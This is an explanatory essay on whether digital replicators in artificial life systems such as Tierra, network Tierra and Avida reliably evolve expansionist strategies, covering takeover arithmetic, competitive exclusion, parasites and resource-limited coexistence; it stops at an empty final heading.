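# Do digital replicators in artificial life simulations reliably evolve expansionist strategies?

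## Expansion, restraint and selection in a simulated population

Artificial life studies lifelike processes in artificial systems, mostly computer simulations. Many of these simulations contain digital replicators, which are programs, patterns or agents that multiply by copying and pass copying errors to their descendants. They compete for scarce resources such as memory, processor time, energy or space. Researchers have built such simulations for almost as long as computers have existed, and the results bear on whether competition among replicators reliably produces expansionist strategies, meaning heritable traits that raise a lineage's share of the resources.

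Evolution in nature often does not produce expansionist strategies, even though selection favours whatever leaves more copies and copies need resources. Many species of plankton live side by side in the surface water of a single lake, competing for the same scarce nutrients, and most worker bees raise their mother's young and have none of their own. The argument that the lineages left after a long time should be the ones that take the most resources must therefore depend on unstated conditions. A researcher can look for these conditions in a simulation by running evolution again with one rule changed.

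### How selection works among programs

Natural selection needs reproduction, heritable variation and competition for limited resources (Taylor, 2014, *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*). None of these requires living tissue. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) note in *Digital Genesis* that Darwin's logic seems to apply to any system of entities that vary, inherit and reproduce at different rates.

Researchers can observe every step of evolution in a computer simulation. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes the process in Avida, a widely used platform dating from 1993. Each digital organism is a short program that runs on its own simulated processor. It reproduces by copying its instructions one at a time into a new stretch of memory. Occasionally a random instruction replaces the correct one, at a rate the experimenter sets. Most of these mutations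 are harmful, but a few let the offspring copy itself faster than its parent did. Its descendants inherit the altered instruction and copy themselves faster too.

Self-copying programs can evolve without anyone choosing which ones reproduce, but in many evolutionary programs the researcher decides what gets to reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) compares this practice to horse breeding: the researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate, and the software breeds from the high scorers. If this imposed fitness rewards grabbing, grabbing will probably evolve, but the result reflects the formula. Thomas Ray, who built the self-copying programs of Tierra in 1991, complained that under such rules "the organisms are not free to invent their own fitness functions" (quoted by Taylor).

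The line between selection that designers impose and selection that arises from replication itself is blurry in practice. In Tierra, a program's success depends mainly on how quickly it can copy itself. Avida's organisms also copy themselves, but its designers give extra processor time to those that solve chosen logic problems, so they partly determine which organisms succeed. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) began with random 32-byte programs, and self-replication arose from mutation and encounters between pairs of programs. Even there, people chose the instruction set and the rules for encounters. Some researchers hold that a programmer always fixes part of the reproductive process in advance. Taylor thinks the extent depends on how a system draws the boundary between organism and environment. A strategy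 may therefore fail to evolve because the simulation's design makes it impossible.

### Four senses of expansion

"Expansion" covers at least four things that a replicator can do:

- Copying faster: Tierra's programs evolved shorter genomes, which take less time to copy.
- Holding more per individual: an Avida organism that performs a rewarded calculation receives more processor time than one that does not.
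- Spreading into empty space: Ray placed a single program in blank memory, and its descendants filled it.
- Taking from others: an Avida parasite lives inside a host and runs on processor cycles stolen from it, while an Avida predator kills a neighbour and gains resources in proportion to what the victim had accumulated.

Calling a strategy expansionist tells readers little unless the sense is specified, because a strategy often expands in one sense but not in another. A shortened Tierra program, for example, copies faster but occupies less memory. The ancestor could already fill the blank memory, so this expansion required no evolution. *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield* points out that many fast-growing microbial cells use chemical pathways that produce less new cell material from each unit of sugar.

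"Reliably" could mean that a result recurs across repeated runs of one system, across parameter settings such as the mutation rate or the food supply, or across systems that different people built on different principles. A claim about digital replicators in general would need all three. Even across repeated runs, one part of a result may recur while another varies. The ecologist Thomas Park spent more than a decade keeping two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. According to Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, one species always eliminated the other, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one. Similarly, Fortuna and colleagues note that viruses that infect bacteria often, but not always, evolve the ability to attack a new host, depending on the order in which mutations arise. One dramatic run of a simulation is therefore weak evidence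 that its outcome is reliable.

In a world of fixed size, no lineage can outgrow the available memory, and no genome can shrink below the instructions that copying requires. Taylor reports that each run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which only neutral variants appeared. Here "unbounded" can sensibly mean, at most, that selection keeps pushing a trait until it reaches a limit that the designers built in, rather than settling short of it.

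### The arithmetic of a takeover

A population growing in a finite world approaches its carrying capacity, which Czuppon and Traulsen (2021), in *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit*, define as the positive population size at which the growth rate is zero. In a simulation, this may just be the number of slots in memory. Suppose the population is at carrying capacity and well-mixed, meaning that any individual may meet or replace any other. One type copies faster, leaving 5% more offspring per generation than the rest, and starts at 1% of the population.

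The quantity to follow is the ratio of this type to everyone else. If k of the N individuals belong to the faster type, the ratio is k to N − k. A generation later it is, on average, 1.05k to N − k. The cap on total numbers cuts both sides in the same proportion, so it drops out of the sum. At 1% the ratio is 1/99 and at 99% it is 99, so it has to rise 99 × 99 = 9,801-fold:

1.05ᵗ = 9,801, so t = ln 9,801 / ln 1.05 ≈ 9.190 / 0.0488 ≈ 188 generations.

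The faster type spreads slowly at first, reaching about 10% of the population after 50 generations, half after 94 and about 94% after 150. With an advantage of only 0.5%, it still takes over, but this takes roughly 1,840 generations.

Hardin illustrated this with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors and pays one 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their joint funds reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to his holdings. The second depositor eventually has all the money. If he began with 1% of it and the bank paid interest yearly, he would need about 94,000 years to reach 99%, which is not long for a species.

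The calculation depends on two assumptions that simulations do not always meet. The first is that "5% faster" means 5% more offspring per generation. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, shows that many laboratory studies instead compare growth rates per unit of time, which overstates selection per generation by a factor of about 1.44 for organisms that split in two. With a 5% advantage in growth rate, the takeover would take about 265 generations rather than 188. The second assumption is that new programs keep replacing old ones. Tierra removes older programs when its memory is full, so births continue and the faster copiers keep gaining. Chevin also models two types with the same carrying capacity, whose growth slows to zero as they approach it. The faster type's advantage then falls to zero too, so the slower type keeps whatever share it still has.

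The calculation starts at 1% because a new mutant, present as a single copy, usually disappears by accident. In a large population of constant size, its chance of taking over is only about twice its advantage, a standard result that Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026) restate and extend in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*. Roughly nine in ten mutants with a 5% advantage therefore vanish, however good they are at expanding, so a run in which one fails to spread is very weak evidence about whether selection favors expansion.

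### What stops a takeover

The general form of the bank story is the competitive exclusion principle, which Hardin stated as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". If two populations that do not interbreed live in the same place and make their living in exactly the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin conceded that observation can hardly refute this, because an ecologist who finds two species coexisting will conclude that they must differ in some way not yet noticed. Simha and colleagues (2022) likewise observe that ecologists who accept the principle must find such a difference behind every case of coexistence. Simulations reduce this difficulty somewhat, since the programmer has a full list of the resources, but they do not remove it, because replicators can become resources for one another, as happened with the parasites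 in Tierra and Avida.

The takeover sum leaves out any effect that a type's success has on its own advantage. Under negative frequency-dependent selection, a type does better the rarer it is. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* (Brisson, 2018) gives the example of a land snail that comes in several colours. Song thrushes learn to look for the most common colour, so snails of a rare colour survive better until that colour becomes common.

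A newcomer might instead leave 5% more offspring than the resident when it is very rare, but lose this advantage steadily as it spreads, until it leaves 5% fewer when it makes up nearly the whole population. Starting from 1%, it spreads at first almost as fast as a newcomer with a constant 5% advantage, but it takes about 160 generations to reach 45%, compared with 90 for the newcomer with the constant advantage. It stops spreading at 50%, where the two types reproduce equally well. If chance pushed it to 99%, its share would fall back towards 50%.

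A declining advantage is not enough for two types to coexist. Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, stress that each type must do better than the other when it is rare. If the newcomer's advantage shrank only from 5% to 1%, it would still take over, in about 430 generations instead of 188. Their test for coexistence is therefore to introduce each type at low numbers into a population of the other and see whether both can increase. Finding the two types together is much weaker evidence, because a snapshot of the original takeover at generation 94 would show them in equal numbers even though one was disappearing.

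In a digital world, a resource that runs down when too many organisms use it can check a type's spread, as happens in some Avida experiments. Brisson warns against assuming frequency dependence whenever types persist together, since each may simply be better at using a different part of the habitat. Frequency dependence can also favor common types. When two types each do better the more common they are, neither can invade the other, and whichever establishes itself first persists. Christie and McNickle note that this may look like ordinary exclusion. Repeated runs would all end in a takeover, but the winner would depend on which type established itself first.

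### Why restraint usually loses

So far the types have differed in how fast they multiply, but replicators can also use up the resource they live on. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) defines a tragedy of the commons as a situation in which competition between individuals reduces the resource they compete for and so lowers the fitness of the whole group. The name comes from the example of herders on a shared pasture. Each herder gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the loss of grass, so each adds another.

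Restraint, a heritable trait that makes a replicator consume or reproduce less than it could, fares badly in a well-mixed population. In a population of a thousand, an individual that leaves one unit of food uneaten can expect to get back about a thousandth of it. The other 999 share the rest, including those that showed no restraint. If greedy individuals have 5% more offspring per generation than restrained ones, they go from 1% to 99% of the population in the same 188 generations as before. The food supply may be collapsing during this time, but a shortage that affects both types equally doesn't change their ratio, just as the bank's confiscations didn't.

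Rankin and colleagues distinguish a collapsing tragedy, in which the resource disappears and the population may die out with it, from a component tragedy, in which everyone is worse off but the group persists. Forest trees are an example of a component tragedy. A tall tree takes light from its neighbours but has to grow more trunk to do so, and a population of tall plants is less productive than a population of short ones would be. *Ten principles from evolutionary ecology essential for effective marine conservation* notes that carrying capacity depends on the organisms' own birth and death rates, so evolution can change it. This can happen in a simulation where food regrows, but not in one with a fixed number of slots.

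Selection can favour restraint when an individual that spares a resource, or its relatives, can use it later. Dionisio and Gordo, in *Controlling excludability in the evolution of cooperation*, trace the tragedy of the commons to individuals' inability to protect their future use of a depletable resource. The ordinary strain of the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* grows fast and gets two molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, from each molecule of glucose, while a slower mutant gets three. The fast strain should outcompete the mutant in a shared flask. *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* reports that when researchers sealed the bacteria into separate droplets, so that each lineage had its own sugar, the slower strain increased from one transfer to the next.

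Spatial structure can have a similar but looser effect. Individuals interact with their neighbours and place their offspring nearby, so neighbours are often kin, and food that one leaves uneaten tends to go to others that carry the same restraint. Some simulated predators and pathogens have evolved to limit their own reproduction in this setting. Rankin and colleagues say this requires individuals to interact locally with close relatives but compete for resources with the population at large. If the extra offspring of a restrained group can only crowd out one another, restraint gives the lineage little advantage.

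Restraint can also benefit the individual directly, without kin selection. A larger territory benefits its owner only while the owner can still collect what grows there, and Rankin and colleagues suggest that travelling time sets this limit. Whether a digital replicator faces such a limit depends on whether its simulation penalises larger territories.

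## Tierra: programs that compete for memory and processor time

In Tierra, one setting determines whether being large helps or hurts a program. Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist, wrote the system as a simulated computer in which memory represents living space and processor time represents energy. He first ran a self-copying program in it on the night of 3 January 1990, expecting to spend years modifying the design. Ray recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993) that the programs began to exploit one another that same night, and that he spent the next two years describing what had evolved.

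### The soup, the slicer and the reaper

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray calls the memory a soup. It usually has room for about 60,000 instructions, drawn from a set of only 32. Every organism has its own simulated processor. An organism can write only in the block of memory it was born in and in a second block that it requests for its offspring, but it can read and run instructions anywhere in the soup. Organisms can therefore evolve to use a neighbour's code, but they cannot evolve the outright demolition common in the programming game Core War, because they cannot overwrite a living neighbour.

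In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction sends the processor to a numbered address, and a mutation in the number usually breaks the program. Tierra instead uses templates, short runs of two filler instructions, 0 and 1, that do nothing when executed. A jump instruction followed by the template 0001 sends the processor to the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern. The search can extend beyond the organism's own block of memory, usually by up to 200 to 400 instructions.

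A routine called the slicer gives each organism a short burst of processor time in turn. Ray could make the burst equal for all organisms or vary it with their size. When organisms fill about 80% of the memory, a second routine, the reaper, starts killing them from the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom, so the risk of death generally rises with age. An organism also moves up a place when one of its instructions produces an error, and down a place when it correctly executes either of two difficult instructions. The reaper frees a dead organism's block of memory but doesn't erase the code in it.

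Variation comes from random errors. The system flips one bit somewhere in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips one bit in an offspring for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3% to 8% of 80-instruction offspring contain a copying error. Most instructions also occasionally produce a wrong result, for example by adding two to a number instead of one.

Ray wrote the first organism, the ancestor, to help debug the simulator. It is 80 instructions long and can only reproduce. It finds the templates at its two ends, subtracts one address from the other to get its size, and requests a block of memory of that size. It then copies itself into the block and divides, which gives the offspring its own processor. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one. A single ancestor and its descendants fill the soup to the reaper's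 threshold, with about 375 organisms, after some 400,000 executed instructions.

### Parasites and their victims

A mutation of one bit is enough to produce the first parasite. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the template 1100 and the end of its genome with 1110. If a mutation changes 1100 to 1110, the organism's search for the end of its genome stops at the copying routine, and it calculates its size as 45 instructions instead of 80. It therefore copies only its first 45 instructions, which do not include the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but its search for a copying routine continues into the surrounding memory. If an intact organism lies within range, the offspring's processor runs that organism's routine and copies the 45 instructions.

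Ray reports that parasites typically appear within the first few million executed instructions of a run. This fits his mutation rates. Copying errors flip the bit that produces this parasite about once in 5,000 to 12,500 births, or once in roughly 4 to 10 million executed instructions, and background mutations flip it about as often. Parasites are thus a repeatable result in Tierra, but this one evolves so easily partly because Ray happened to choose two templates that differ by a single bit.

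The parasite runs its host's instructions on its own processor. It takes no memory or processor time from the host, so it harms the host only by competing with it. It is a strong competitor because it has less to copy. At the ancestor's rate of about ten cycles per instruction, a parasite copies itself in about 450 cycles and the ancestor in 800. In the terms used earlier, this is expansion by faster copying.

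The parasites' advantage depends on having hosts nearby. As parasites fill the soup, fewer of them are within range of a host's copying routine. Their searches fail, and each failure counts as an error that moves them up the reaper's queue. As parasites die off, hosts recover, which lets the parasites recover in turn, and the two populations rise and fall in a cycle. This is negative frequency-dependent selection, and it arose without any rule designed to protect rare types.

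Hosts of 79 instructions then evolved some resistance to parasites, though Ray does not identify the mechanism. When he placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of these hosts, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Resistant hosts dominated some runs for long periods. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance, but Ray tested 14 other parasites of that length and they all failed.

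Organisms that Ray calls hyper-parasites had a more damaging defence. When a parasite's processor finishes running an ordinary host's copying routine, it returns to the parasite's own code. A hyper-parasite's routine instead sends the processor into the hyper-parasite's reproductive loop, where instructions reload the processor's registers with the hyper-parasite's location and size. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite. One hyper-parasite was 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but differed from it in 19 of them.

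Hyper-parasites gain processor time by taking it from parasites. They drove the parasites to extinction and took over the soup. With no parasites left to take from, each hyper-parasite then had only its own processor.

The soup now contained mostly close relatives, and social forms of 61 instructions appeared. After copying itself, a social organism jumps to a template at the tail of a neighbour, and the processor runs off the neighbour's end and back into the start of the organism's own code, so it can reproduce only next to a similar organism. Ray thinks selection favoured this because it allowed shorter templates, which made the genome 24% smaller than the ancestor's. Social organisms help one another, but this does not restrain their reproduction, since a smaller genome takes less time to copy. Eventually cheaters of 27 instructions invaded. A cheater sits between two social organisms,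 captures the processor as it passes between them, and sets it to copy the cheater instead.

The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions. It is good evidence that selection will find ways to exploit neighbours if the rules allow it. It is weaker evidence that exploitation keeps growing, because the parasites ran short of hosts and the hyper-parasites ran out of parasites. Ray describes the appearance of parasites as typical, but does not say how often the later stages of hyper-parasites, social forms and cheaters recur. Replicators in a later system, Stringmol, survive their parasites by copying more slowly, but none of the defences Ray describes involves slower copying.

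### How the slicer decides what counts as more

The slicer can make an organism's burst of processor time proportional to its size raised to a power, p. A program of length L needs roughly ten cycles for each instruction it copies, so its copying time is proportional to L, while the processor time it receives is proportional to Lᵖ. Its rate of reproduction is therefore proportional to Lᵖ divided by L, or Lᵖ⁻¹. If p is 0, every organism gets the same burst, and a program twice as long reproduces half as fast. If p is 1, the extra time exactly offsets the extra copying, and Ray calls the rule size-neutral. If p is 2, a program twice as long reproduces twice as fast.

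Under selection for small size, genomes shrank to as few as 22 instructions, and the time for a first copy fell from 839 cycles to 146, which Ray reports as a 5.75-fold gain in efficiency. The gain came from a genome 3.6 times shorter and a drop in the work per instruction from about 10.5 cycles to 6.6. Communities often died out when mutations hit half or all of the individuals in each generation, and the fastest safe improvement came when mutations hit one individual in four.

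Ray repeated the run at that rate, changing only the random numbers. Genomes shrank every time, but some runs never got below 27 or 30 instructions, however long he let them continue. Faster copying therefore evolved reliably in this setting, but chance affected how short the genomes became. A population stuck at 30 had reached a design that no small change could improve, even though a shorter program could work.

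Under the size-neutral rule, communities stayed near the ancestor's size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million more, organisms about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. Ray never saw such a community return to small sizes or grow substantially larger. When he set the slicer to favour large organisms, genomes usually grew step by step and levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, but in one run they passed 23,000. One organism of that length would occupy more than a third of the memory in a soup of the usual size.

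Even the size-neutral rule may favour length slightly. The ancestor spends about 800 of its 839 cycles copying, and the remaining 39 or so mostly on tasks such as measuring itself, which take no longer in a longer program. If it carried 80 useless extra instructions, it would get twice the processor time and have twice as much to copy, but those 39 cycles would not double, so it would finish its first copy about 2% sooner. An advantage of that size can eventually let the longer program take over, but it does not explain why the change came so late and so abruptly.

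Useless instructions did accumulate. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated how much of each genome affected what the organism did when paired with other organisms from the same run. In a size-neutral run of six billion instructions, the longest genomes grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but their functional content did not grow. The ancestor contained the equivalent of about 70 functional instructions, while a later organism of 397 instructions contained about 34.

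In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish varied the exponent p from 0.9 to 1 in a soup of 131,072 instructions. He already knew that genomes shrink when p is below 0.9. When p was exactly 1, they grew until a single organism filled more than half the memory, which left no room for its offspring, and the simulation stopped. This resembles a tragedy of the commons that ends in collapse, although the growth could have come from chance as well as from selection. In Ray's size-neutral communities, by contrast, genomes stopped growing at a few hundred instructions.

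Ray found the clearest case of an individual organism getting a larger share of memory and processor time at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions. The organism's genome was only 36 instructions long, but it requested 72 cells of memory for each offspring and left half of them unused. In that run, the slicer gave each organism processor time in proportion to the size of its memory block, not its genome, so the empty cells doubled the organism's processor time.

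The same organism had also evolved a faster copying loop, which copied three instructions on each pass instead of one. Each pass took 18 cycles, or six per instruction, compared with ten for the ancestor. Three of the 18 cycles compensated for the false size, and without them the loop would have needed only five cycles per instruction. Because the organism received a double share of processor time, it effectively needed three.

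Claiming unused memory is an expansionist strategy in that each individual holds more, but it helped only because the slicer counted empty cells, and only while others weren't doing the same. Once every organism claims double, none has a larger share than its neighbours, the soup holds half as many organisms, and each still uses the extra cycles. The organisms are then in the same position as the tall forest trees described earlier.

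### Which programs can live together

To study coexistence separately from evolution, Ray turned mutation off and stocked the soup with chosen organisms, under settings that favoured small ones. He first paired a 79-instruction organism with slightly larger ones, starting each run with one individual of each size. When the larger organism had 80 or 81 instructions, the two populations settled into a small cycle that repeated exactly. When it had 82 instructions or a few more, the populations fluctuated irregularly and neither had an advantage. The smaller organism began to show an advantage against a 90-instruction organism, and it eliminated a 93-instruction organism after about 6 million executed instructions. An 89-instruction organism that needed about 40% more processor cycles than normal to copy itself disappeared in under a million executed instructions.

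By the takeover arithmetic, the 79-instruction organism should also beat the 80-instruction one, because it has about 1% less to copy. But with such a small advantage, it would need more than 700 generations, or over 200 million executed instructions, to go from 1% to 99% of the population, so a slow takeover can look like coexistence for a long time. An exactly repeating cycle suggests something more stable than a slow takeover. But Ray did not test whether each type could recover when rare, so the case for lasting coexistence is incomplete.

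His experiment with a parasite has a clearer outcome. He stocked a soup with 20 size classes of host, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest remained. He then set up the same community again and added a single type of parasite, the original 45-instruction one. After another run of the same length, 15 host classes and the parasite remained.

Ray compares the parasite to a keystone predator, a species that helps many others persist in a habitat, typically by limiting the strongest competitor. He does not show that the parasite worked this way, and he describes only one run with it and one without. Still, the result conflicts with the idea that a fast-copying, exploitative type must eliminate all others. Evolving communities also stayed mixed, with about a dozen size classes persisting together after the first 100 million instructions. They were most diverse when mutations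 affected one in eight or one in sixteen individuals per generation, a lower rate than the one that shrank genomes fastest.

### Tierra on a network

Organisms in the original Tierra had become only modestly more complex, so Ray built a version that ran across many computers at once. Ray explains in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* that he wanted to find conditions in which selection would favour organisms with several types of cell. A cell here is a separate stream of execution, and cells differ in type if they run different parts of the genome. The new version also gave organisms places to move to, so it could be used to test whether spreading would evolve.

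*Network Tierra* (Ray, 1998) describes running Tierra on about 150 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. It ran on each as a low-priority program, like a screen saver, and went to sleep for ten minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse. Organisms could move between machines in search of processor time, but an organism sent to a sleeping machine died. Ray reports that 37% of the machines were asleep over one 48-hour period.

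Ray expected small organisms that reproduced only locally to win, as they had in the original system. He therefore added the "apocalypse", which killed everything on a machine at random intervals. *The Apocalypse* (Ray, 1997) describes it as "an absolute selection against non-migratory organisms", since any lineage that stayed on one machine would eventually die out. Because Ray made migration a condition of survival, the migration seen in network Tierra is not evidence that replicators spread without being forced to. Evolution could still change how organisms chose a destination and how many cells they grew.

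The seed organism had ten cells. Two each copied half the genome, and the other eight gathered data about other machines and looked for one with a fast processor and few cells already on it. In early runs, a programming error left organisms unable to sense about 90% of the network. The useless sensory cells usually disappeared within a day. The organisms that replaced the seed grew more and more reproductive cells until they reached the program's maximum of 256. Ray's account of the *Non-functional Sensory System* (1998) describes one whose 256 cells together copied a genome of 4,352 bytes in 202 cycles, after which it moved to a machine picked at random.

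After Ray's programmer, Joseph Hart, found the error, the sensory cells persisted. Ray reports in *Functional Sensory System* (1998) that the reproductive and sensory tissues both stayed small, at 4 to 32 cells, and that organisms evolved many rules for choosing a destination. According to Blakeslee's news report *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, the organisms tended to go to machines that stood idle at night.

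Repairing the sensors created an unplanned comparison. Organisms with broken sensors added cells right up to the designer's limit, while those with working sensors, descended from the same kind of seed organism, stopped far below it. In the paper's *Discussion* (1998), Ray concludes that information about the network was worth more than the cells and genes needed to gather it. He does not explain why this also kept the reproductive tissue small, so the runs show that growth to the limit was avoidable but do not identify what limited it.

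### When novelty stops

The number of cell types did not increase in those first successful runs. Ray reports in *Evolution of Complexity* that the sensory tissue later split into two tissues with different tasks, which raised the number from two to three. He saw this as a first sign of the growth in complexity he was looking for. He wrote that the original Tierra, after a long period of rich adaptation, "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". Standish writes that Tierra and Avida produced a rich variety of organisms at first and then petered out.

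A common explanation is that the environment is too simple. Once organisms have shortened their code and exploited the few weaknesses in the rules, few improvements remain. Interactions between organisms should in principle keep creating new problems, and Ray originally hoped that they would drive self-reinforcing growth in complexity. In the original system they did so only for a time. Ray also says that computers may be a poorer medium for evolution than organic chemistry, and that his experiments may have been too small and too short to tell.

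Ray wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that a larger version of the original experiment would "certainly not" escape stasis. He was still not convinced in 2006, in Second Part To Hell's *Interview with Tom Ray*, that a really large network would produce an explosion of new forms. If he is right, more memory would give Tierra's organisms more room to fill without giving them new ways to compete for it. Avida's designers instead enriched the environment by rewarding calculations and, in some experiments, by supplying several resources that are depleted with use.

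## Avida: coexistence when resources run short

In Avida, the supply of resources largely determines whether one lineage takes over or several persist. Unlike Tierra's organisms, Avida's cannot use one another's code, but they can earn extra processor time by performing calculations. If the reward for a calculation shrinks as more organisms claim it, a type that relies on that reward gradually loses its advantage as it becomes common.

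### Protected programs and paid calculations

*Speciation in Digital Organisms* (Chow, 2005) describes a world with a fixed number of cells, each with room for one organism. An organism builds its copy in its own memory. When it divides, Avida places the offspring in another cell and kills any organism already there. Organisms can therefore displace others only through their offspring, and they cannot choose which organisms are displaced. This basic set-up has no equivalent of Tierra's parasites. Luis Zaman later added parasites to Avida, and they increased the diversity of hosts, according to the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL).

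How fast an organism reproduces depends on how many instructions it needs to make an offspring and how fast its processor runs. Avida sets processor speed in proportion to a score called merit. The starting score depends on genome length, since a longer genome takes longer to copy. Merit rises when the organism reads in numbers and correctly performs a logic function on them, such as NOT or AND. Avida checks only the answer, so organisms can evolve any method of reaching it. The calculation takes instructions, which delay copying, so performing a function speeds up reproduction only if the extra processor speed more than makes up for the delay.

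Early experiments gave the same reward however many organisms performed a function. In *Evolution of stable ecosystems in populations of digital organisms* (2002), Cooper and Ofria instead tied each function to its own resource. The resource flows in at a set rate, and the reward falls as organisms use it up. In *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013), Olson, Mirmomeni and colleagues cite Cooper and Ofria's work for the finding that a population with unlimited resources ends up as a single species.

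### Most species at a moderate supply

In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues tested how the number of species depends on the supply of resources. Each population had 3,000 organisms and no spatial structure, so a newborn could replace any individual. Each of nine logic functions had its own resource, and all nine resources flowed in at the same rate. This rate varied between experiments from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update (the time an average organism takes to execute 30 instructions). The researchers ran 25 populations at each of seven rates, usually for 400,000 updates.

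Every run began with a simple ancestor that could copy itself but perform none of the functions. It lived on the basal energy that Avida gives all organisms, which never runs out. Genomes were fixed at 100 instructions, and each copying introduced an average of 0.5 mutations.

The number of species peaked at intermediate inflow. It averaged about 3.5 at 10 units per update, which is one unit of each resource for every 300 organisms, and about three at 100 and 1,000 units. At the lowest and highest inflows, it stayed close to one. No population ended with more than six species. When the researchers doubled the length of the runs at 10 units, the average levelled off at around 3.5.

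The researchers then tested whether the species could coexist. They took a community of six species that had evolved at 1,000 units per update, turned mutation off, and introduced each species at low numbers into a population of the other five. Every species increased, and all six trials ended with the same proportions of species. Ray did not run this test of recovery from rarity on his mixed populations in Tierra, so the evidence for stable coexistence is much stronger in Avida.

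The six species divided the resources unevenly. One specialised in a single resource and another used five, but each of the six consumed more of at least one resource than any other species. Chow suggests two reasons why no community reached nine species, one for each resource. Some functions, such as NAND, need so few instructions that they can be worth performing even when many other organisms already perform them, which leaves fewer unused resources for newcomers. Other functions, such as EQUALS, rarely evolve at all.

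The organisms do not mate, so the researchers defined species by ancestry, splitting a population where its branches had been separate for long enough. They set the threshold so that three-quarters of runs with inexhaustible resources would count as having a single species, so the low count when resources are abundant is partly a result of that choice. But Chow tried stricter and looser thresholds and found the same peak. Olson and colleagues also report that such counts agree well with a more direct method, in which researchers turn mutation off and see which types remain.

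### Why abundance favours the fastest copier

Diversity fell at high inflow because the rewards stopped depending on how many organisms claimed them. Avida caps how much of a resource an organism can absorb. At an inflow of 100,000 units per update, about 33 units of each resource arrive for every organism, so a type can become common without running short of resources.

A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose one type lives on resource A and another on resource B. Both resources flow in at the same rate, and each type divides its resource equally among its members and reproduces in proportion to what each member gets. The A type also copies itself 5% faster. If it makes up a fraction p of the population, its rate of reproduction is proportional to 1.05/p, and the other type's rate is proportional to 1/(1 − p). The two rates are equal when

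1.05/p = 1/(1 − p), so p = 1.05/2.05 ≈ 0.51.

The faster copier, type A, settles at 51% of the population. If both resources are so plentiful that every organism absorbs the maximum, the terms p and 1 − p disappear, and type A reproduces 5% faster however common it is. It therefore takes over, as in the earlier calculation.

At the highest inflow, Chow and colleagues found that the population was dominated by a single specialist, the species that could grow fastest. The simplest functions supplied enough energy for every organism, so the winners did not use the extra instructions that more complex functions require. Organisms still competed for the 3,000 cells, but their advantage now came from copying faster instead of finding an unused resource.

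At the lowest resource inflow, performing a function used more energy than it yielded. The dominant organisms lived on the basal energy alone, as their ancestor had. Scarcity of the nine resources therefore did not guarantee coexistence in Avida.

### Using more resources is not always better

Using more kinds of resource is an expansionist strategy in the sense that each individual holds more. Chow tested this strategy by starting populations with generalists that could use all nine resources. These organisms had evolved in a special environment that rewarded using many resources. Diversity again peaked at intermediate inflow, with slightly fewer species than before at 10 units per update.

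In one run that produced four species, the generalist's descendants lost many of its functions. By the end, one species used four resources and the other three used one each, with no overlap. Selection favoured using fewer resources because dropping a function whose resource others had already depleted saved instructions and let an organism copy itself faster, so the narrowing was not a form of restraint.

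Avida doesn't let researchers adjust the fitness penalty for using many resources, so Østman, Lin and Adami (2014) built a separate model for *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes*. Each individual has an affinity for each of nine resources, and high affinities reduce fitness. When resources were scarce and the penalty was highest, about one specialist type evolved per resource. With no penalty, about two lineages typically remained at the end of a run, but a slow takeover was still under way. When the researchers ran the model for much longer with mutation off, one type replaced all the others.

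When resources were abundant, a single type took over in the model, as in Avida. The model's winner was a generalist because every resource was plentiful enough to be worth using, whereas Avida's winner ignored the more demanding functions to save time. How demanding it was to use another resource therefore determined whether the winner used many resources or few.

When resources were very scarce, diversity stayed high in the model but fell in Avida. Østman and colleagues think it fell because Avida organisms can reproduce slowly without any of the nine resources. If so, the loss of diversity at low inflow comes from Avida's guaranteed basal energy and is not a general effect of scarcity.

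In one run of the model, a mutant gained access to two more resources at update 15 and reproduced roughly twelve times as well as its rivals. It displaced them all, but its descendants then depleted those resources, so the benefit of using them shrank. The population later split into four types. Each split needed at least two mutations before the new type and the old one could coexist.

Walker (2012), in *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, also used Avida, but with a different reward scheme in which harder functions earned more. Diversity was again higher with limited resources than with unlimited ones, and it peaked at intermediate inflow. When Walker made evolved communities compete, those that were more diverse and those whose members were less generalist tended to leave more descendants, though neither tendency was strong. Among randomly assembled communities,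 however, more generalist ones tended to do better, so specialisation seems to have helped mainly when the species had evolved together.

### Living on leftovers

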